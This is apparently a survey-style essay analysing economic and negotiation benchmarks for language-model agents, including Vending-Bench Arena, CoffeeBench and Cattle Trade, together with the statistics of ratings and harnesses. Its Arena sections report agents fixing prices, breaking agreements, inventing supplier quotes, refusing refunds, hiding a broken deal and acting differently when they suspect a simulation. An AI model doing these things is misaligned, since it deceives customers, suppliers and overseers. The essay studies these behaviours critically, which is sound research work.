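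Zheng and colleagues conclude that models may excel at isolated tasks but struggle to combine managing stock with positioning themselves in the market. But they didn't test the tasks in isolation, and poor bidding alone could explain many of the low profits, since most of the weak models won little stock. Qwen3 30B-A3B was shut out of the market because it never produced a valid bid. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a formatting failure, so it isn't evidence that the model struggled to combine skills.

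Dividing profit by margin suggests that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had revenue of about 137,000 dollars, but Flash made almost twice as much profit. o3 may have bid without considering what it could charge later, or it may have set its prices too low, which would be a mistake in pricing alone. The averages can't distinguish these explanations, but the logs of bids and prices could.

### Bankruptcy that couldn't happen

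Market-Bench declares a shop bankrupt when its funds fall below zero. Under the settings in the published experiment, a shop could spend all its money but couldn't go bankrupt, because the simulator rejected bids the shop couldn't afford and shops paid nothing to hold stock.

The fraction of active shops fell to about 40%, and Zheng and colleagues describe the rest as effectively inactive. A shop can become inactive by failing to win stock even if it still has plenty of cash, so the share of inactive shops is not a bankruptcy rate.

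The profit formula also reduces the penalty for overbuying, because it subtracts the cost of the goods a shop has sold but not the cost of those left unsold. Suppose a shop buys stock for 20,000 dollars and sells half of it for 12,000. Its recorded profit is 2,000, although it has 8,000 less in cash than before and so can't bid as much at the next auction. In the last round, there is no next auction, so overbuying doesn't affect the shop's profit at all.

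### How the two games differ

SidConArena links bargaining to production and bidding, while Market-Bench links bidding to pricing and, weakly, to advertising. Market-Bench agents never negotiate one-on-one, so they can't make concessions or play two buyers off against each other. But they must set a public price without knowing what their rivals will charge, which SidConArena doesn't require.

The total gain can grow much more in SidConArena than in Market-Bench. If Ada needs Energy for her converter and Ben needs Food for his, a swap can let both converters run and make both players richer. In Market-Bench, the supplier offers 1,000 units every round, and one shop's purchase leaves less for the others. Shops can raise their combined profit by bidding less or charging customers more, but they can't produce more goods.

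Both games allow deception but leave little room for it. A SidConArena agent can claim on the message board that it doesn't need Ships, but others can see many of its goods. It also can't break a deal, because trades take effect as soon as both sides confirm them. SidConArena doesn't model non-binding promises, reputation or betrayal, as its designers acknowledge. In Market-Bench, a shop can call its goods green even though the simulation contains no green goods. The slogan may attract more buyers, but it doesn't mislead a rival about the shop's strength or intentions, so it isn't a bluff in the sense used here.

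### When firms do go bankrupt

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) ran a simpler market in which firms did fail. Five copies of a model each run a firm selling the same product for 365 simulated days. Each day, every firm sets a price and decides how much stock to buy. A unit costs 1 dollar, and each firm pays 2 dollars a day in overhead. A firm starts with 500 dollars and leaves the market permanently when its cash falls below zero.

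A Market-Bench shop can keep its money by doing nothing, but an Agent Bazaar firm has to pay overhead and will run out of money within 250 days if it sells nothing. It has to sell enough above cost to cover the overhead, so setting a low price now may put it out of business later.

In the basic version, each customer compares three firms and buys from the cheapest. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, 13 of 15 (87%) went bankrupt over three runs, compared with 67% for GPT 5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and a surviving firm then raised its price to more than three times the cost. Sonnet's firms settled at an average price of $1.94.

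This is a large difference between models in the same market, but three runs is a small sample. It also isn't clear evidence about combining skills, because a firm that knows a unit costs 1 dollar and sells it for less may be failing at ordinary pricing or trying to outlast its rivals. Trying to outlast them is risky when they are copies of the same model following the same strategy.

The rules can also bankrupt firms that refuse to sell at a loss. When customers could compare all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had instructions to keep their prices above unit cost. The cheapest firm can take every customer who arrives that day, even if its price is only slightly lower, while the other four still have to pay their overhead.

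### Trading, production and credit together

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) combines most of these features in a coffee supply chain. Two farmers grow beans, two roasters process them, and two retailers sell the coffee to the public. All six firms are language model agents that can message each other and trade freely for 90 simulated days.

Sugiura and colleagues test a model by having it run one roaster while Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The roaster has to negotiate for beans and find buyers for the roasted coffee, which expires after 21 days. It can also sell on credit, but a sale that looked profitable loses money if the customer goes bankrupt before paying.

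The score is net income, which accounts for overhead and losses from spoiled stock. The results below are averages over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Agent running the roaster | Net income (dollars) | Revenue (dollars) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15,925 ± 3,541 | 35,560 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14,369 ± 773 | 45,778 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5,577 ± 1,424 | 37,276 | 24% |
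| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5,040 ± 863 | 28,272 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3,559 ± 583 | 22,823 | 28% |
| Rule-based program | 3,163 ± 3,475 | 20,735 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2,644 ± 869 | 24,872 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2,471 ± 24 | 32,338 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −210 ± 1,021 | 23,125 | 8% |
| Program that does nothing | −2,806 ± 0 | 0 | – |

Three current models earned less than a program that follows fixed rules, although the program's results varied so much that three runs are too few to rank them reliably. The program prices its coffee using its own costs and recent market prices, buys within its cash and capacity limits, and stocks up before a festival. Like TrackerAgent in Cattle Trade, it uses fairly simple rules to connect several decisions well enough to compete with some of the models.

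The gap between the top two models and the rest is much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 had slightly more revenue than Sonnet 5.5 but made about a third as much net income. Opus evidently found customers and produced enough coffee to supply them, but it kept only 24% of its revenue after paying for the goods, compared with Sonnet's 52%. According to Sugiura and colleagues, the top two models sold at higher prices, and Sonnet also bought its inputs much more cheaply.

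This apparent difference in bargaining may also reflect how well the agents plan. A roaster that lets its beans run out may have to accept a farmer's price, and one with coffee about to expire may have to sell at a discount, so poor planning can lower an agent's margin even if it haggles competently. Sonnet's lead also comes from games in which it traded with copies of itself, which may have suited its way of negotiating.

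Memory is a less likely explanation here than in games with short notes. Every agent keeps its full history until it approaches a limit of one million tokens, then continues from its own summary. Agents can also save notes and write programs to help with calculations. They may still overlook something in a long record, but they don't have to reconstruct most of the game from 300 tokens, as agents in Cattle Trade do.

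## Markets where rival agents can make agreements and break them

Agents can't back out of a trade in SidConArena, but they can break promises about prices in Vending-Bench Arena, a game from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents and also lets them run real shops. For example, two agents might agree by email not to sell cola for less than 2 dollars, and either could lower its price the next day. Some agents have broken such promises and some have lied to their suppliers, but it is much less clear whether this made them any money.

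### A year with a vending machine

Arena grew out of Vending-Bench 2, in which a single agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with 500 dollars, and its score is the money it has after 365 days. It has to find suppliers, haggle with them, keep the machine stocked and set prices. It also pays daily fees and deals with suppliers who try to cheat it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

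Slides published by AI Engineer (2026) show that the harness gives the agent email, internet search, and tools for sending money, restocking and changing prices. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. That is far more than a model can take in at once, so the agent must periodically replace its older history with a shorter version, which is called compaction.

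In Arena, several agents each run a vending machine in the same place. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. Andon Labs doesn't ask them to collude or lie, but it tells them to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. In *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) compares the incentive to collude or lie with the incentive to commit tax fraud, which is profitable for anyone who isn't caught.

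Agents in this game can easily get away with breaking agreements. They can report each other to the management, but it never acted on a report. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) quotes the automatic reply that every report gets: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon."

### The agreement at $2.15

In the July 2026 round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because each agent used a human pseudonym.

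All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Sol promised the others that they would all sell out within a couple of days at a profit, according to Reece's (2026) summary of TechCrunch's report. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation, then followed the price cut, and Sol asked the management to punish Opus 5 for following it. At other points, according to TechFeed, Opus 5 proposed that each machine sell different products. It also rejected a price floor because such an agreement might violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, although dividing up a market can violate the same law. Later it offered to end the price war. Its recorded reasoning contained a plan to look cooperative while continuing to undercut the others on the products with the highest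 margins.

By Andon Labs' count, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across all runs, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After abandoning an agreement with Kimi, Opus 5 waited a week to tell it, while Kimi lost customers to two cheaper machines.

These counts are hard to compare without knowing how many agreements each agent made. An agent that makes 40 promises and breaks 11 is more reliable than one that makes two and breaks both. It also matters which agent broke an agreement first. If Sol sells at $2.14 and Opus 5 then does the same, a strict count could record two breaches, although most people would blame only Sol.

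Opus 5 also moved into wholesale without being told to. It offered rivals bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices. Suppose Ada can buy bottles for $1.20 and Ben pays $1.50. She sells him bottles for $1.40 on condition that he charges at least $2.15. He saves 10 cents a bottle, she earns 20 cents on every bottle she sells him, and she can now charge $2.14 without fearing that he will undercut her. Her skill at buying has given her some control over his prices, so this counts as integration in the sense used here, whether or not it is legal. The published accounts don't establish that the scheme earned Opus 5 anything.

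### When undercutting pays

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) mentions that customers in Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose 90 customers a day each want one bottle, and three machines share them equally at $2.15. Each machine sells 30 bottles and earns 30 × 0.65 = $19.50 a day. If Ada cuts her price to $2.14 and the others don't react, she sells all 90 bottles and earns 90 × 0.64 = $57.60.

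Now suppose the others notice after D days and start a price war that leaves everyone with no profit for the rest of the game. If T days remained when Ada cut her price, she gains by cheating only if

57.60 × D > 19.50 × T,

or T < 2.95 × D. If her rivals react after one day, cheating pays only when at most two days remain. If they take a week, it pays when at most 20 days remain. An agent that cheats in the first month of a year-long game has probably made a mistake, unless it expects its rivals to forgive it or to cheat first.

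The game also has a known last day, which makes agreements fragile. Nobody can punish Ada for undercutting on day 365, so she has no reason to keep her promise then. If Ben foresees this, he has nothing to lose by breaking the agreement on day 364, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. People often cooperate in such games anyway, and a language model may not reason that far ahead.

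The gain from cheating also depends on stock. If Ada's machine holds only 40 bottles a day, cheating earns her 40 × $0.64 = $25.60, a daily gain of about $6 instead of $38. If all three machines were going to sell out at $2.15, cheating would lose her a cent on each bottle and would only sell them sooner. So if Sol's promise that everyone would sell out was true, Sol had little reason to break the agreement. To judge whether cheating is worthwhile, an agent has to know its own stock, its rivals' stock and the number of days left.

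In a much smaller project, a single developer ran 162 games of So Long Sucker between language models and also found that a different model did best when the game was longer. John Nash and three colleagues devised the game in 1950. Its four players can form any alliances they like, but no rule enforces them, and every alliance must eventually end because only one player can win. The model that did best in longer games may have timed its betrayals better, but it could equally have been better at remembering a long game. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

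### The record from the other game

Sol won the July round of Arena with a final balance of about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. These figures come from TechFeed, which summarised other outlets' reports, so they are less reliable than figures from Andon Labs.

Several outlets nevertheless reported that Opus 5 won with $11,182. That was its average balance over five runs of Vending-Bench 2, where it has no rivals. TechRepublic describes the figure as the result of a year of "competitive vending machine operation", although it notes in the same article that Sol won in Arena. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports the figure as the highest average balance of the three competitors. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Opus 5 won with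 a profit of $11,182 "only by repeatedly lying and breaking deals."

An agent playing alone has no rivals to make agreements with, so broken agreements can't explain the record. Lying to suppliers and ignoring refund requests could have contributed, because an agent can do both without rivals. Opus 5 did break agreements in Arena, where it came second.

The two versions also ranked earlier models differently. In results that Petersson presented at the conference, Claude Opus 4.7 was first in the solo game and GPT-5.5 was third, but GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in Arena. Arena might reward skill at dealing with rivals, which the solo game doesn't measure. With so few runs, the order might also have changed by chance.

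### Did the lies make money?

The lies that could most clearly raise profit are the invented supplier quotes. Opus 5 told suppliers that others had offered it better terms when they had not. A discount applies to every bottle, so ten cents off 4,000 bottles would save 400 dollars, as much as the gap between Sol and Opus 5.

Refunds mattered less. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs of Arena, while Sol paid $655. Sol won even though it paid about $108 more per run, an amount equal to 1.5% of Opus 5's final balance.

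Andon Labs has published enough about five other pairings to compare how deceptive the models were with how much they earned:

| Pairing in Arena | More deceptive model | Higher balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
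| Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |

The less deceptive model earned more in four of the six pairings, so a model can win without lying more than its rival. But three of those four wins were by OpenAI's models over Anthropic's, and these models differ in much more than honesty. The table also doesn't prove that lying is useless, because Opus 5 might have earned even less if it had been honest.

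GPT-5.5 is the best example of a model that won without lying. According to Andon Labs, the prices it cited to suppliers were real, while Opus 4.7 made some up. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5 did join price cartels, which cost customers money, but cartel members who keep their word don't deceive each other. Andon Labs counts cartels as misconduct along with lying and unpaid refunds, which makes sense for a company interested in safety, but only the lies and broken promises are relevant to bluffing.

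Claude Opus 4.8 seems to point the other way. Andon Labs found none of the lying it had seen in earlier Claude models, and less price-fixing. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7, both alone and in Arena. Honesty may have cost it money. Opus 4.7 talked its suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and invented quotes could account for part of that discount.

Opus 4.8's other mistakes would have been no less costly if it had lied to its suppliers. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than 9,000 dollars for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty. In Arena, it priced cola well above its competitors and kept the price there after sales had stopped, which it justified as "premium positioning".

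Memory problems may have caused some of Opus 4.8's trouble. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes. At its maximum reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and went through more than twice as many compactions. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suggests that the agent could remember things for longer because it had less reasoning to store.

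Petersson offers another explanation. According to Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.8, the company removed a part of the training that was meant to teach business skills. If that part had also taught the model to haggle with invented quotes, removing it would lower both profit and deception, even if the deception had never earned anything.

Claude Fable 5 lied more than Opus 4.8 but still came last in Arena, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In the five runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only agent that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which may be relevant, but the share of its emails that were about coordinating prices was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

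A direct test would be to copy a game just before an agent sends a lie, then play it out many times, with the lie in half of the copies and a truthful message in the others. The difference in final balances would be the value of that lie. Andon Labs already has most of the tools for this, because it copies its real businesses at a chosen moment and lets agents continue in simulation. It used this method to replay a listener's request to one of its radio stations 25 times for each of four models.

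### How to tell that an agent lied

The traditional definition of lying depends on what the speaker believes and intends. Logs contain only statements and actions, so researchers have to infer beliefs and intentions by comparing a message with other evidence.

The simplest check is to compare an agent's claims with the facts. If an agent tells a supplier that a competitor has quoted $1.20, the simulation's records will show whether the agent received that quote. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 cited quotes that didn't appear in the simulation's data. The model also promised a supplier exclusivity while ordering from others. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf allow the same check, since the software records who the werewolves are.

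A false statement can be an honest mistake, though. An agent that has been through several compactions may remember a quote of $1.20 for crisps as a quote for cola, and repeat the error in an email to the supplier. If the false quotes nearly always favour the agent, honest error is a less likely explanation, because faulty memory should sometimes produce quotes that are too high. Many messages, such as "I want us both to do well", also can't be checked against any fact in the database.

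Researchers can also compare a message with the agent's recorded reasoning, the text that a model writes before it acts. This reasoning is the best evidence of what the agent believed. Opus 5's offer of a truce looks like a lie, rather than an ordinary offer, mainly because its reasoning contained the plan to keep undercutting.

A model's recorded reasoning can include reasons that played no part in its decision, or omit the ones that did. Comparisons between models are especially risky, because a model whose developer reveals less of its reasoning will look more honest. Reasoning can also contradict itself, so a researcher who reads only one passage could draw the wrong conclusion about the model. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that "could pass as 'market stabilization' with plausible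 deniability".

The remaining comparison is between an agent's message and its next action. Sol promised not to sell below $2.15 and then charged $2.14. Its price shows that it broke the agreement without any need to interpret its reasoning, and the breach came so quickly that a change of mind seems unlikely. A breach after a longer delay would be weaker evidence that the promise was insincere. If Ada keeps her promise for a month and then lowers her price because Ben has lowered his, she may have been sincere when she made it. An agent can also lie without breaking its word, if it plans to cheat as soon as cola becomes cheap but never gets the opportunity.

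All of these methods have difficulty with silence. Opus 5 may have made no false statement during the week it let Kimi K3 believe that their agreement still held. It deceived Kimi, but on the traditional definition it lied only if it already meant to break the agreement when making it.

A case of deception is most convincing when the agent's message was false, its reasoning included a plan to mislead, and its next action followed the plan. Counting only such cases would miss a lot of deception, since agents may avoid the kinds that are easy to catch. Andon Labs noticed that Fable 5 colluded and lied but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to get it to. They speculate that its limits depended more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it would do, and they warn against reading too much into one evaluation.

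### Six runs and a simulated street

Sol finished about 400 dollars ahead of Opus 5, which is a narrow lead for six runs. To get a rough idea of the uncertainty, suppose that balances in Arena vary as much as Sonnet 5.5's income did in CoffeeBench, where the standard deviation was 22% of the average. For balances of around 7,200 dollars, that is about 1,600 dollars per run. The standard error of the difference between two averages over six runs would be

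1,600 × √(2/6) ≈ 920 dollars,

if the two balances were independent. A gap of 400 could then easily be luck, while the gap of about 4,000 between these two models and Kimi K3 probably wasn't.

The counts of misconduct have the same weakness. Eleven broken agreements are not independent observations, because one failed truce can lead to another in the same run. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear about 10% of the time. Andon Labs acknowledged that its finding about who started the cartels in Arena rested on only five runs, and it ran 24 more.

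A different objection is that the agents often knew they were in a simulation. Someone who bluffs at poker can be honest in the rest of her life, and a model told to maximise its balance in a game might reasonably treat deception as part of the game. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If this objection is right, Arena measures how models play business games and is weak evidence of how they would treat real customers.

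According to TechFeed, Petersson replied that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. A model that wrongly concludes its customers are simulated could cheat real ones. That risk is a good reason not to dismiss the results, but they don't measure how often models would make this mistake.

Awareness of the simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 once decided against colluding because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks when the model declined to do something unethical, it was usually because of the possible consequences. Part of its apparent improvement over Opus 4.7 may therefore come from expecting to be penalized in the game. Petersson says copying a real business reduces this problem because the agent starts with a real history. The effect was strongest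 in the first few turns after the copy.

The objection matters less for whether agents can combine strategic skills. If an agent offers a false truce, keeps its machine full and takes its rivals' customers while they hold their prices, it has combined these skills whether or not it believes the customers are real. But a low score becomes harder to interpret, because an agent that never lies in Arena may be unable to plan a profitable deception or may choose not to.

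## How prompts, memory, opponents and luck affect the scores

An agent's score in a combined game can change a lot even when its ability to bid, bargain and bluff stays the same. The software around the model limits what it can remember, opponents differ in strength and style, and some shuffles give an agent better cards than others. Researchers need to know how much these factors matter before they attribute a poor score to a failure to combine skills.

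### What a model can remember in Cattle Trade

Müller and Müller write that no model matched TrackerAgent's card counting "despite receiving the same observable information in its prompt." A model does receive roughly the same information over a whole game, but not at any single decision. TrackerAgent has an exact record of every event it has observed, while a model has to rely on about ten recent events, the visible cards and its notes.

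A model can note down events before they drop off that list. Three running totals, one for each rival's money, would take up perhaps 30 of the 300 tokens, so the limit doesn't prevent a model from keeping count. But the model has to decide what to write and get the sums right every time. Müller and Müller didn't vary the size of the notes, so we don't know how much of its lead TrackerAgent would keep if the harness printed the totals in the prompt.

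The harness also silently changes some moves. It rounds a bid of 45 down to 40 and raises a bid that is too low to the smallest valid one. If a model names a rival it can't challenge, the harness substitutes the first valid rival and animal. These changes keep the game going, but they can distort the record of how an agent played. For example, if Ada leads an auction at 30 coins and repeats her bid of 30 to show she is still interested, the harness would apparently raise it to 40, and the log would then count it as a bid against herself.

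### Adding memory and perception separately

The most direct way to measure such effects is to change one part of the harness and keep the model the same. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, did this with four single-player games: Sokoban, Tetris, Candy Crush and the number puzzle 2048. Their perception module turns the screen into a list of objects and coordinates. Their memory module stores recent positions and moves, and prompts the model to reflect on its last move. They tested six models with neither module, with each one alone and with both. These are the average scores over three runs of 2048:

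| Model | Neither | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

Without memory, the three weakest models did much worse than a player that chose its moves at random, which averaged 100.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models repeating moves that the game had already rejected. Memory improved these models' scores enormously, but only to about the level of random play, so the improvement shows little strategic skill.

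In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, memory alone did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, while perception raised it from 1 to 6. In Candy Crush, among the ten models tested both with and without the full harness, OpenAI's o3 rose from fourth to first with it and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, although o3 played only once in each condition. None of these games involves an opponent, so we can't infer from the results how much memory would help in an auction.

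More recent work also finds large effects. *Agentick* (2026) reports that a harness that encourages reasoning multiplied the scores of small Qwen models by 3 to 10. One model's score rose from 0.023 to 0.228 when the harness showed the game as a grid of characters, but was only 0.181 when the harness described it in sentences. In *RevengeBench* (2026), agents run experiments to work out the rules another program follows. They did better with their full history than when the harness cleared it each round. GPT-5.5 also did better in every game at high reasoning effort than at low effort, the setting Müller and Müller used for their models. According to *Mingbird* (2026), changing the harness moved a model's score by as much as 28 points on a test of general assistants in one comparison, and reversed the rankings of models in another.

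### When the harness helps with strategy

A harness can also supply part of an agent's strategic reasoning. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in negotiation scenarios from business school courses. The models used an ordinary harness in one condition and, in the other, a harness that added steps for tracking what the other side seemed to want and choosing goals and tactics for the next round.

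The extra steps mostly helped weaker models. In negotiations over several issues, ERNIE 4.5 rose from 12th place to 7th. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such models struggle to reason about several issues jointly, which would be a failure of integration. The harness gave them only a procedure for using facts they already had. But the procedure includes guessing what the other side wants, so the models may instead have been bad at that one skill.

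The same steps made some models worse at arithmetic. In these negotiations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated its payoffs correctly 80.0% of the time with the ordinary harness and 56.8% with the longer one. Zhu and colleagues think the extra text may have overloaded the model.

The prompt alone can have a similar effect. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes prompts for Werewolf that require an agent to state what it believes each player's hidden role is and what effect it wants its next message to have. Together, these two instructions raised the villagers' win rate for every model tested. An agent with these prompts looks better at combining inference with persuasion, but the researchers gave it the idea of combining them.

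### What Elo and TrueSkill estimate

Elo ratings come from chess. If Ada has a rating of A and Ben has a rating of B, the method predicts that her average score against him, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, will be

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

If Ada is rated 1,600 and Ben 1,400, her expected score against him is about 0.76. If she led by 400 points, the odds would be ten to one in her favour.

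After a game, Ada's rating changes by K × (result − expected score), where the constant K sets how quickly ratings move. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, uses a K of 4. With a K of 20, Ada would gain 4.8 points by beating Ben but lose 15.2 by losing to him, because a loss would be more surprising.

The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating wouldn't change any prediction, so a rating of 1,500 can't be interpreted without a reference point. *LLM CHESS* (2025) provides one by including a player that moves at random, rated about −122.

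Updating ratings after every game also makes them depend on the order of the games. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by fitting the ratings to all the negotiations at once. They also use each side's share of the surplus, not just who did better, and correct for who spoke first and who played which role. On negotiations set aside for testing, their method's squared prediction error was about a quarter lower than Elo's.

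Elo is designed for two-player games. One can apply it to a four-player game by treating the finishing order as six separate results, one for each pair of players, but those results aren't independent. For example, if a lucky card wins Ada the game, she gets three victories from it.

TrueSkill directly handles games with several players. It represents each player's strength as a bell curve. The mean μ is the best estimate, and the standard deviation σ measures the uncertainty. New players normally start with a μ of 25 and a σ of about 8.3. The method assumes that a player's performance in any game is their strength plus some random variation, and that the best performance wins. After each game, it raises the estimates of players who finished higher than expected and lowers those of players who finished lower than expected. The curves narrow as evidence accumulates.

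For two players in the same game, the probability that Ada finishes ahead of Ben is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where β is the size of the random variation, normally about 4.2, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If their ratings are equal, the probability is 50%.

### The same program with two ratings

Both methods summarize a player's strength as a single number, which works well if a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones. In bluffing games, a player can easily beat a strong opponent and lose to a weaker one.

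Suppose a pool contains trusting agents, who usually accept face-down offers, and sceptical agents, who usually counter them. All of them have an Elo rating of 1,000. A habitual bluffer beats trusting agents 80% of the time and loses to sceptical agents 80% of the time. If nine tenths of its games are against trusting agents, it wins 74% overall, for a rating of

1,000 + 400 × log₁₀(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1,182.

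If nine tenths of the bluffer's games are against sceptical agents, its rating is about 818. It plays exactly the same way in both pools.

In Müller and Müller's results, for example, TrackerAgent's TrueSkill rating was 28.7 in the main ranking, where most games were between models, and 30.8 in the games where one model faced three programs. EconomyAgent's rating rose from 22.1 to 26.4. Neither program changed between the two sets, which share 28 games.

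A uniform rise in the ratings wouldn't matter, but the gap between TrackerAgent and EconomyAgent shrank from 6.6 points in the main ranking to 4.4 in the other. With TrueSkill's default settings, and ignoring uncertainty in the ratings, TrackerAgent would finish ahead of EconomyAgent in 87% of games with the first gap and 77% with the second. Chance may explain some of this difference, but the programs also faced different mixtures of opponents.

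Researchers can keep ratings comparable by testing every new agent against the same opponents, whose ratings never change, as in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026). A new agent's rating then depends on which opponents were originally chosen, but not on which other agents have joined. The agents in that competition also used their results against these opponents to improve, so a high rating doesn't establish that they would beat unfamiliar ones.

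### Why self-play and mixed games can disagree

When copies of one model play each other, they can raise their average score only by creating more surplus together. An agent playing a different model can also score well by taking a larger share of the surplus.

In PieArena, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked much higher when it negotiated with other models than when it negotiated with copies of itself. With the ordinary harness, copies negotiating a job offer created 80% of the possible surplus on average. That put it 11th out of 13 and below pairs of business students, who averaged 87%. When it negotiated with other models over several issues, it ranked first for its share of the surplus, though its lead over several rivals was within the margin of error. The two formats also used different scenarios, so the results aren't perfectly comparable.

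These results are compatible. Suppose Ada takes 60% of an 80-dollar surplus, while Cara splits a 100-dollar surplus evenly. Ada ranks higher by share, but she earns 48 dollars and Cara earns 50. Stronger models generally did well in both of SidConArena's formats, but the two formats may rank models differently.

The role an agent plays can matter almost as much as its ability. Zhu and colleagues estimate that if two equally skilled models haggled over the price of a home repair, one role would get about 62% of the surplus. They estimate that the best model in their overall ranking would get about 64% against the worst if neither role had an advantage. They had every pair of models play both roles equally often so that the easier role would not favour either model.

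### Nineteen wins in 28 games

Gemini 3 Flash won 19 of its 28 games (67.9%) against the Cattle Trade programs. This is a small sample, so its true win rate could be quite different. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 49% to 82%.

The interval is wide, but it is far above the 25% win rate expected of an average player. Such a player would win 19 or more games in only about two of every million sets of 28, so we can be confident that Gemini 3 Flash is better than the average of these programs.

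The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which won 14 of 28 games, is less clear. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 28% of the time. Müller and Müller would need about 335 games per model to estimate a win rate near 68% to within 5 percentage points.

Breaking the results down further makes the estimates even less certain. If a model won all four of its games against one combination of programs, the interval for its true win rate would still run from 51% to 100%.

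Small samples also make it hard to measure the effect of the harness. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), an agent won 3 of 10 games without help and 6 of 10 when the harness supplied relevant skills. A difference this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time, so the paper treats it as only suggestive.

### The luck of the deck

Even a strong agent's scores vary widely from one game of Cattle Trade to the next. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 6,232 points with a standard deviation of 4,026, and its scores ranged from zero to over 10,000.

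Müller and Müller conclude that the order of the deck probably matters more than where an agent sits. They reach this conclusion by comparing the spread of scores, in points, with differences in win rates between seats, in percentages. These have different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The spread in scores also comes partly from different opponents and from randomness in the models' replies. The conclusion may well be right, but they acknowledge that it needs a controlled test.

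One way to reduce the effect of luck is to replay the same deck with the players in different seats, as in duplicate bridge. Four agents could play a deck four times, moving one seat to the left after each game. If the deck favors the third seat, each agent gets that advantage once.

Suppose three quarters of the variation in an agent's scores comes from the luck of its seat with a particular deck. If seat luck cancels out completely when we compare two agents, only a quarter of the variation remains, so we could measure the difference between them as precisely with 25 games as with 100 ordinary ones.

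Replaying the same deck wouldn't completely cancel out luck in Cattle Trade, because the players' choices affect which seat draws each card. If Ada draws a horse in one game but makes a challenge instead in the replay, the horse stays on top of the deck and Ben may draw it. The donkeys, and the money they bring, would still arrive in the same order.

### What programs and people show about a score

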